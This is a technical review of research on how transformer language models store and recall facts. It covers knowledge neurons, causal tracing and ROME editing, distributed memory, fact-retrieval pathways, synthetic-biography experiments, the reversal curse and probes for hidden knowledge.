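"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selected feed-forward neurons whose attribution scores were at least a fifth of the maximum for most wordings of a fact, since a neuron that matters for only one wording may be responding to its grammar. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because the paper adjusted the required share of wordings until the average for each relation fell between two and five. Pairs of facts about the same relation, such as two capital cities, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and pairs from different relations shared almost none.

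Setting the coefficients of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The knowledge neurons therefore help produce the right answer, but on average the answer keeps most of its probability without them.

Dai and colleagues also collected web sentences that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact, then masked the answer. The neurons for Dublin as the capital of Ireland averaged an activation of 5.77 on a sentence calling it the country's "capital and largest city", but −0.30 on one inviting visitors to enjoy "Ireland's famed city". These neurons respond to the relation between the two names, so a question that doesn't express that relation clearly might leave them inactive.

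### Tracing and rewriting a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find which internal states matter for a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject, the Space Needle, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. In further runs, they kept the noise but restored the original state at one position and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state carries information that the answer depends on.

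Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The team concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve properties of the subject while processing its name, and that attention later copies the relevant one to the end of the sentence.

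To test this, they rewrote facts with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It gives "key" a different meaning. The key is now the whole list of coefficients in a layer, and the layer's second matrix $W$ (in its original orientation) maps this list to an output. To make a chosen key $k_*$ produce a new output $v_*$, ROME changes the matrix to

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

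Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which coefficients tend to be active together, and including it limits the effect on other facts.

Suppose an edit to the two-cell layer changes the answer for the pattern (0.9, 0.2) from Paris to Madrid. Without the correction $C$, 42% of the change would also apply to the pattern (0.2, 0.9), because the two patterns overlap (0.36/0.85 = 0.42). If $C$ is computed from exactly these two patterns, the overlap cancels and the second pattern keeps its answer, Rome. With more facts than cells, however, no matrix can cancel every overlap.

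Meng and colleagues tested the edits on 7,500 false statements. For the edited statements and their paraphrases, the table shows how often the false answer became more probable than the true one. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, it shows how often the true answer stayed more probable.

| Method | Edited statements | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
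| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these methods that changed the fact across different wordings while leaving facts about similar subjects mostly unchanged. Its advantage over the knowledge-neuron edit suggests that a pattern across a whole layer represents a fact better than a few neurons do. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answers about Seattle's landmarks, which require a second edit.

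### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

Editing a fact does not necessarily work best in the layers where causal tracing locates it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, but edits in that range still worked. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

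A ceiling effect may explain part of this result. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

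An edit in one layer can plausibly override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and a large enough addition anywhere can outweigh the rest. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply an answer, but not that it supplied the original one. The original fact may even remain in the weights after the edit. Causal tracing is still evidence about which states carry a fact while the model runs, but ROME's success adds little to that evidence.

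### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether these methods find knowledge at all. They applied Dai and colleagues' search to English grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, the search picked out the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and a second neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Grammar was about as easy to localise as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

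Turning off the plural cell made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely. That word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it usually precedes a plural one. The cell seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Turning off the selected cells also changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of the grammar tests.

ROME's edits were similarly shallow. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which they say should not be called knowledge.

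The grammar result is a good reason not to treat knowledge neurons as a special store for facts, since the same search also finds neurons for other regularities in word choice. The failures in reverse are weaker evidence, because unedited models also struggle to recall facts in reverse, as Calderon and colleagues found with WikiProfile. An edit that works in only one direction may therefore resemble how models store ordinary facts. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge to hold up under reversal and synonyms, but a pattern of words may be enough for a fact to count as encoded. If so, under-use is unsurprising, since a pattern tied to particular words will fail when a question uses others.

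### Storage spread over many cells

Single cells also account for little of what a layer does. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied in 2020, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 cells were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its cells. When a cell's top word did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of". This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that an answer keeps most of its probability after they turn off its knowledge neurons.

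There is also a theoretical reason to expect facts to spread over many cells. If every fact needed its own cell, a layer with 4,096 cells could store only 4,096 facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, analysed an alternative in which every fact changes many weights slightly. In its simplest form, the layer is a single matrix, the sum of one small matrix for each fact:

$$M = \sum_{j} v_j k_j^\top, \qquad M k_i = v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_i) + \sum_{t\neq i} v_t\,(k_t\cdot k_i).$$

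Here $k_j$ represents the subject of fact $j$ and $v_j$ its answer. In the second equation, the first term is the answer to fact $i$, and the second is cross-talk, the interference from every other fact whose key overlaps with $k_i$. Such a matrix is called a Hebbian memory. For gated feed-forward layers, Garcia and colleagues replace the dot product of two keys with a more selective measure of similarity, which reduces the interference.

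A gated layer built in this way with $W$ parameters can provably store on the order of $W/\log W$ facts, which is close to the theoretical maximum and matches how storage grows with size in real language models. For a layer with 4,096 cells and inputs of length 1,024, the formula gives about 330,000 facts if its unknown constant is 1, roughly 80 times as many as storing one fact per cell. The true constant could change this figure considerably, but the advantage over one fact per cell grows with the length of the input vectors.

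Garcia and colleagues also prove that almost any feed-forward layer can take the form of a Hebbian memory. The proof is algebraic and holds for untrained layers too, so it does not show that a pretrained model organises its facts this way. The capacity result is better evidence, because a model with one cell per fact could not store as much as real models do.

### Feed-forward cells and sparse autoencoder features

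If each fact uses many cells and each cell serves many facts, individual cells may be the wrong thing to examine. Researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few features from a large set. They hope each feature will have a single meaning. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are easier to interpret than the model's own cells.

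In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, 9,216 neurons were compared with the features of an autoencoder, which number about 16,000. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | Cells | Autoencoder features | Cells of an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a short description | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Detecting properties of a text | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Separating properties that often occur together | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

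Keeping only the ten most active cells for each token raised the first score from 0.71 to 0.77, almost level with the autoencoder. These results call for caution because an untrained model, which has no knowledge to find, also scored high. Both methods beat it only slightly on the first two tests, so their similar scores may partly reflect how easy the tests are.

Cells and autoencoder features both did worse on a test closer to factual knowledge, and neither isolated individual facts. The test measures whether changing a few cells or features can alter one attribute of a subject, such as Japan's capital, without altering others, such as its continent. Changing cells altered the intended attribute about 1% of the time, and changing autoencoder features did so 0.2% of the time. The other attributes stayed the same in at least 95% of cases, but this is little evidence of precision because the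 edits hardly changed anything.

One member of the team also examined 50 cells and 50 autoencoder features without being told which were which, and found no clear pattern in 36 of the cells and 35 of the features. Geva and colleagues' annotators had found patterns in every key, but they studied a much smaller model and counted a pattern if it appeared in at least three of 25 texts. Most cells in modern models may therefore have no simple meaning, and autoencoders do not obviously solve the problem.

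Learned features may not correspond to anything in the original layer. Ye and colleagues compared the layer's values with the features of a transcoder, a network trained to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. About 66% of the transcoder's features had no close counterpart among the values, and only 3% had a very close one. The transcoder may have separated mixed cells into simpler parts, or it may have introduced features that the model doesn't use. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, so a feature that seems to represent a fact is weak evidence that the model stores the fact in that form.

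### Why storing a fact may not be enough

Spreading facts over many cells saves space but can make the facts harder to retrieve. Garcia and colleagues measure this with the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a rival. In the two-cell layer, the input (0.9, 0.2) gives Paris a margin of 0.7 over Rome, while (0.6, 0.5) gives it a margin of only 0.1. If noise subtracts 0.1 from the first number in each input and adds 0.1 to the second, the first input still yields Paris, but the second input yields Rome.

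A layer stores a set of facts if every margin is positive when the layer receives the exact keys. Inside a transformer, however, the layer's input comes through attention, which mixes in information from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested the effect of this mixing in a small transformer that reads one key token surrounded by meaningless tokens and must then give the matching value. They trained the attention part on its own, froze it, and inserted feed-forward layers of different widths that had learned the facts separately. A layer stored every fact as soon as its smallest margin rose above zero, but the transformer still made mistakes in recalling the facts until the margin was clearly larger.

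The margin shrinks as a layer stores more facts. For $F$ facts whose keys and values point in random directions, in a layer with $m$ cells and inputs of length $d$, the guaranteed minimum is

$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If this minimum is 0.4 with 100,000 facts, it falls to about 0.13 with 200,000. Both layers store all their facts, but the second tolerates much less noise. Keys that resemble one another reduce the margin further, so a model may find it harder to recall facts about subjects that it represents in similar ways.

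A transformer can also bypass a feed-forward layer that stores the facts it needs. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), researchers inserted a fixed fact-storing layer into a one-layer transformer and trained the rest around it. The transformer could have memorised the facts in its attention weights instead, so they swapped in a layer with different facts and checked whether the answers changed to match. The transformer relied on the inserted layer when they applied several design restrictions, such as removing the residual connections and fixing two of the attention matrices. Pretrained language models don't have these restrictions, so they may also store some facts in their attention weights.

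## How a question reaches a stored fact

A feed-forward layer supplies a stored fact only when its input matches the right pattern, so recall depends on how the model builds that input from the words of a question. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 unfinished sentences that the model completes correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple", where Beats Music is the subject and ownership is the relation.

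They found that the model retrieves a fact in three steps. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of the subject's name. Information about the relation moves to the last position in the sentence, where the model must predict the next word. Attention at that position then extracts the required attribute from the subject's vector.

### Following the information

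Only attention moves information between positions, so cutting an attention link shows whether the answer depends on it. Geva and colleagues cut links by setting the attention score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. If the last position gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three earlier tokens, cutting the first link changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. They cut each link in several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J) because the information might otherwise pass through the next layer.

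Cutting the links from the last position to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Cutting the links to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues multiplied the subject's vector by the output matrix and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens to see what the vector contains. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's starting vectors in GPT-2. Turning off ten consecutive feed-forward layers early in the model cut this share by about 88%, while turning off attention cut it by less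 than 30%.

The answer usually arrives through attention. In 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the right answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention selects one attribute from many rather than copying the most prominent one. Attention heads also store some facts. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head already linked the subject's name to the answer.

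Word order makes the first step harder. In "Beats Music is owned by", the causal mask prevents the subject's vector from depending on the relation that follows. The model therefore has to collect attributes of Beats Music before it has any information about which one is relevant. If training has not linked an attribute to the name, attention cannot retrieve it.

The details differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that models based on Alibaba's Qwen rely more on attention than on feed-forward layers to recall facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer can instead store all of a subject's attributes in the starting vector of its name and use a small feed-forward layer to select one according to the relation. In both accounts, the model still has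 to link the attribute to the subject and then use the relation to select it.

Recall can fail because the subject's vector lacks the attribute or because the state at the last position doesn't select it. A question can also describe the subject without naming it, which makes recall less reliable according to work cited in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026). A later section covers fine-tuning data that weakens attention to the subject. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their experiments show what recall requires but not which step fails when a model gets a question wrong. Experiments that control how a model learns its facts are more informative about which step fails.

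### Facts that question training could not extract

Allen-Zhu and Li produced failures of the first kind with synthetic biographies. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. In the basic version, every person had one six-sentence biography that gave the name once and the attributes in a fixed order. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

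The model memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. It also learned the answers in its fine-tuning data, but it answered only 9.7% of questions correctly about the other half of the people, who were not in that data. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, which came directly after the name in every biography. A model more than five times as large, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed. So did models tuned with LoRA, which changes the model so little that forgetting is an unlikely explanation.

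Changing the pretraining text made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on people not in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They trained a linear classifier to predict a person's attributes from the model's final-layer state at different points in the biography. When the model had trained on a single fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to everything that came earlier, such as the birth date and university, and a question that gives only the name lacks that context. When the model had trained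 on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict nearly every attribute before the text mentioned any. A second probe gave the model only the person's name, and its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

These facts count as encoded because the model reproduces them when it is given the biography. But it still could not recall them after fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 people. This is the clearest case of SFT failing to close a gap that began in pretraining.

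Mixing questions into pretraining worked much better than adding them afterwards. When a model trained on the single biographies together with questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. However, question-and-answer pairs made up 80% of the entries in this mixture, far more than in ordinary pretraining text.

Varied text about some people can also help a model recall facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the pretraining data, then fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Real pretraining data contains many well-known people described in varied wording, so complete failure is probably less common in real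 models than in the basic experiment. The risk is higher for facts from uniform records when no similar records vary in wording.

### When practice after memorisation works

A model can still learn to retrieve a fact through ordinary prompts after memorising it in one fixed form. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless token and the answer. After 20 passes over 100 facts per relation, the model answered 36% of ordinary prompts correctly. One pass of fine-tuning on half of the facts, with a single ordinary prompt for each relation, raised accuracy on the other half to 76%.

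For the relation between books and authors, eight passes over a single fact with a single prompt were enough for the model to answer every question in the same wording and about three quarters of those in other wordings. The model also did better when it had memorised the facts more thoroughly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on half of the facts, it scored 35% on new wordings if it had previously seen the facts three times, and 98% if it had seen them 20 times.

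In Wu and colleagues' data, the answer came immediately after the name and the placeholder, so the model could not tie it to other attributes. This probably explains why their result differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's. Wu and colleagues' model had also learned ordinary language beforehand. Fine-tuning can apparently teach a model a new way to retrieve many facts at once, provided the model has linked them to the subject's name.

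In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. One version of each model was trained on the biographies and then the questions, and another was trained on both in random order. Both versions stored the biographies, but the version trained in random order scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about the remaining people.

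Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it retrieves an attribute from a biography with its state just before it answers the matching question. In Llama-3.2-3B, recall usually succeeded when the similarity between the two states exceeded a threshold. For people's occupations, 76% of the pairs passed this threshold after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. When a probe could not read the right attribute from the question state, it could often read it from the biography state. Zhang and colleagues call this causal evidence that the mismatch prevents recall, but showing causation requires changing the state, and a probe only reads it.

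### Practising a form of request before learning the facts

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first separated practice with a form of request from training on the facts, then changed the state directly. Most of their experiments used the open model Pythia-410M and made-up country-capital pairs.

In the first stage, one copy of the model trained on 1,000 facts in five forms: a statement ("The capital of A is B"), a label ("Capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, a short dialogue, and an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B"). A second copy trained on an equal amount of text that gave the same facts only as statements. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical text containing 1,000 new facts. Each new fact appeared about eleven times, always as a statement.

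The team then tested 300 of the new facts with eight prompts. The table gives the share of facts for which the model produced the right capital, averaged over eight training runs.

| Prompt | Practised statements only | Practised five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
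| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

Both copies were almost perfect on the original statement of the new facts, and the probabilities they gave to the right answers did not differ detectably. But when the prompt looked like an item in a list ("- Capital of X:"), the copy that had practised only statements never gave the right capital, while the other copy gave it for 97.7% of the facts. Since the training on these facts was identical, the difference must come from the earlier practice. Training the statement-only copy four times longer on the new facts left its score on the list form at zero.

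The practice helped even when it used false facts or facts about something other than capitals. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, later accuracy on the list form was still 63.9%, and after practice with currencies it was 90%. Without earlier practice, writing 5% of the new facts in the five forms raised list-form accuracy on the others to 38.1%, and writing 20% raised it to 74.4%. Rewording 5% of the facts as other statements had almost no effect (0.3%). Varied statements had repaired the missing link to the name in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, but that link was not the problem here.

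The new skill was less general than the 97.7% figure suggests. The list form differs from the practised label form only in its opening dash. The five-form copy scored only 16.5% on "X's capital is" and 22.7% on "X capital:", two forms that share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any practised form. Its accuracy on one of the longer statements fell. The model seems to have learned to answer after particular endings more than to answer requests in general.

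How the prompt ended mattered just as much for the statement-only copy. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised its accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Across 16 prompts, average accuracy was 2% when only the last token matched the training sentence, 42% when the last two matched, 59% for three and 97% for four. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request made little difference.

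### Replacing the state before the answer

Jang and colleagues call the hidden state at the last token before the answer the *context state*. In the route that Geva and colleagues traced, attention selects an attribute at this position. Jang's team ran the statement-only copy on "- Capital of X:" and, at layer 4 of 24, replaced the state at the colon with the state at "is" in "The capital of X is". This raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3% without changing any weights. Putting the colon's state into the statement instead lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

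Replacing the hidden state at the country's name had no effect, and neither did inserting a random vector of the same size at the colon. The information about the country was therefore already usable, and the failure occurred at the last position. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, by contrast, the model had never linked the attribute to the name.

The inserted state supplies a way of asking that works across facts and relations, while the answer comes from the country named in the prompt. To check that the state didn't bring the answer with it, the team took the state from a question about a different country's capital. If that state had carried an answer, the model would have named the wrong capital, but accuracy was still 95.1%. States from prompts about currencies and populations worked nearly as well, at 94.6% and 92.8%.

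Much of the effect comes from the word "is". Replacing the state before the first layer is the same as changing the colon to "is", and this restored 94.8% of the answers. At layer 4, a state from the unrelated sentence "The weather today is" restored 73.4%. At layer 6, a state from that sentence restored only 1.8%, while states from prompts about a country still restored 70–78%. At that depth, the state's usefulness depends on the prompt being about a country as well as on its final word.

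A single direction in the model's internal space accounts for most of the difference between the two endings. The team found it by subtracting the model's average state at the end of "The value of X:" from its average state at the end of "The value of X is". Adding this direction to the model's state on the failing list prompts raised accuracy to 92.1%, even though neither sentence mentions capitals.

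### Changing the state only while the model learns

The replacement shows that the context state controls recall once a model has learned a fact. Jang and colleagues also tested whether the state during learning affects which questions work later. They trained the statement-only copy on the usual sentences but shifted its state just before each answer:

$$h' = h + (\bar h_{\text{request}} - \bar h_{\text{statement}}).$$

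Here $h$ is the context state for the training sentence, and the two averages are of context states for a different form of request and for a statement. The team computed both averages from other facts. For each training sentence, they randomly picked the list form, the label form, the question form or no shift. After training, they tested the model without the shift on "The capital of X:" (or the matching prompt for birth years), a form they had not used to compute the shift.

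| Model and facts | No shift in training | Random shift | Shift towards request forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

The training sentences were the same in every condition, so a fact's later accessibility depends partly on the model's internal state when it learns the fact. Plausibly, training adjusts the weights to produce the answer from that state, so the model fails to produce it when its state at test time is very different. The random shift also helped, particularly in Qwen, so some of the gain may come from variety alone. All three request forms used for the shift end in a colon, as does the test prompt, so the experiment does not establish transfer to entirely different requests.

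These results may not carry over fully to facts from pretraining. The models learned invented facts from uniform sentences, and they practised answering before or while learning those facts. In ordinary SFT, the model has usually learned the facts before it practises answering questions. Pretraining also provides some practice with request forms. When the first stage included no such practice, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B answered only 4–5% of the list prompts, but Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3%. All three reached 99.7% after practising the five forms, so how much this practice helps depends heavily on what a model has already learned about answering.

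### The reversal curse

Models fail to answer some questions because the questions ask for a fact in the opposite direction from the training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, each in 30 wordings but always in the same order. After training on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the 175-billion-parameter model gave the right name for 96.7% of new prompts that contained the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of prompts that contained the name. For facts trained with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse.

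When the model had learned a fact with the name first, prompting it with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Larger models did no better, and adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help. However, models can easily reverse a fact when the original sentence is in the prompt. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to word order rather than to a poor understanding of inverse relations.

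The training loss explains much of this. Leaving out the connecting words, the loss for a sentence in which $A$ comes before $B$ is

$$-\log P(A) - \log P(B\mid A).$$

The second term rewards the model for producing $B$ after $A$, but nothing rewards it for producing $A$ after $B$. Training can therefore add Apple to the attributes of Beats Music without adding Beats Music to Apple's. ROME's edits have the same one-way effect.

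Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in real facts. When asked about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because the reversed questions covered only parents whom GPT-4 had already named and the order of the facts in its training data is unknown. GPT-4's privacy training might also have made it avoid some answers, although Llama base models showed the same pattern.

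### Missing storage or missing access

A failed reversal could mean that the model never stored the link from $B$ to $A$, or that it stored the link but cannot retrieve it. Most of the evidence from controlled training supports the first explanation. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified one-layer transformer, training in one direction leaves all the candidate names tied when the question is reversed. The weights that should favour the right name contain no information about it.

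They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" alone left accuracy on "Bob's wife" at zero. Adding sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" raised it to nearly 50%, although no training sentence gave Alice as the answer to a question about Bob. According to their theory, training on the added sentences stores the reverse link in the weights. The method's accuracy was near 100% for one-token names but only 10% for three-token names.

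Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion by training models to restore hidden words. This training can teach a model to predict $A$ from $B$. On invented celebrities, it raised reversal accuracy to 86.4% for BERT and 45% for a Gemma model, but accuracy was 0% for both when $A$ was never hidden. Even after successful training, the internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that the models had stored the two directions separately. This comparison covered only 20 facts and could have missed a more complex connection between the two directions.

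But the weights do contain enough information to work out the reverse answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A\mid B) \propto P(B\mid A)\,P(A).$$

Suppose a model gives the description "director of *A Journey Through Time*" a probability of 0.5 after Daphne Barrington's name and 0.0001 after every other name. Trying each name in turn would identify Barrington, even if the model has no direct link from the film to its director. Multiple-choice options, like those in WikiProfile's reversed questions, make this easier.

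A model can therefore fail on a reversed question even though it encodes the fact, because it has no direct link in the direction of the question. A different ending or context state cannot create a link that training never formed, so the model needs further training or a way to generate and check candidate answers. The cause is harder to establish in real models, because pretraining may have presented the fact in both orders and formed a weak reverse link.

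## Whether hidden states know more than the answers show

Calderon and colleagues measured encoding from a model's behaviour, by asking it to complete the text of an article. Researchers can also look for knowledge in a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes while producing an answer. If a probe of these states identifies the right answer better than the output probabilities do, the model has hidden knowledge.

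In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They gave a model a statement and its negation, then trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to one and are not both near one half. Any property that holds for exactly one of the two statements can meet these conditions, so the probe may find something other than truth. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues trained probes on labelled answers. They detected many errors from the hidden states and found cases where a model encoded the right answer but generated a wrong one. Their probes transferred between similar tasks but not between very different ones.

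### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a measurement. They define a model's knowledge of a question as its ability to score right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ with right answers $A$, plausible wrong answers $W$ and a scoring method $S$,

$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\right].$$

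The term in the sum is 1 when the right answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in the correct order. Random scores would give about 0.5. Scores based on output probabilities measure external knowledge, and scores from a probe measure internal knowledge. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal knowledge exceeds the best external score, averaged over a set of facts.

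In one of their questions, Gemma-2-9B had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes the B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the probability that the model generates each answer, the probability it gives to "correct" when asked to judge that answer, and the probe's score.

| Answer | Right? | Generating it | Judging it correct | Probe |
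|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the correct order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K_q$ is 0.375. Scoring by judgment raises $K_q$ to 0.625, with the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counted as a failure. The probe orders every pair correctly, so its $K_q$ is 1, which is 0.375 above the best external score for this question. But $K_q$ depends only on the order of the answers. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than a 0.5 chance of being right, so a yes-or-no classifier with a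 threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers.

### Answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers. The probe was a linear classifier that read the model's hidden state after a question and a candidate answer. They trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding, each with one right and one wrong answer.

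The probe beat every output score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its average $K$ was higher than that of the best output score by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, an average of 40%. These are relative differences, not the share of facts that are hidden. For example, if the best output score had a $K$ of 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe's $K$ at 0.7. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap for Qwen3-32B was 12.5%.

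Asking the model to judge an answer worked better than either score based on generation, which largely explains Llama's small gap. So some knowledge that a model fails to produce still shows up in its outputs when someone suggests the answer. Calderon and colleagues found a similar advantage for multiple choice.

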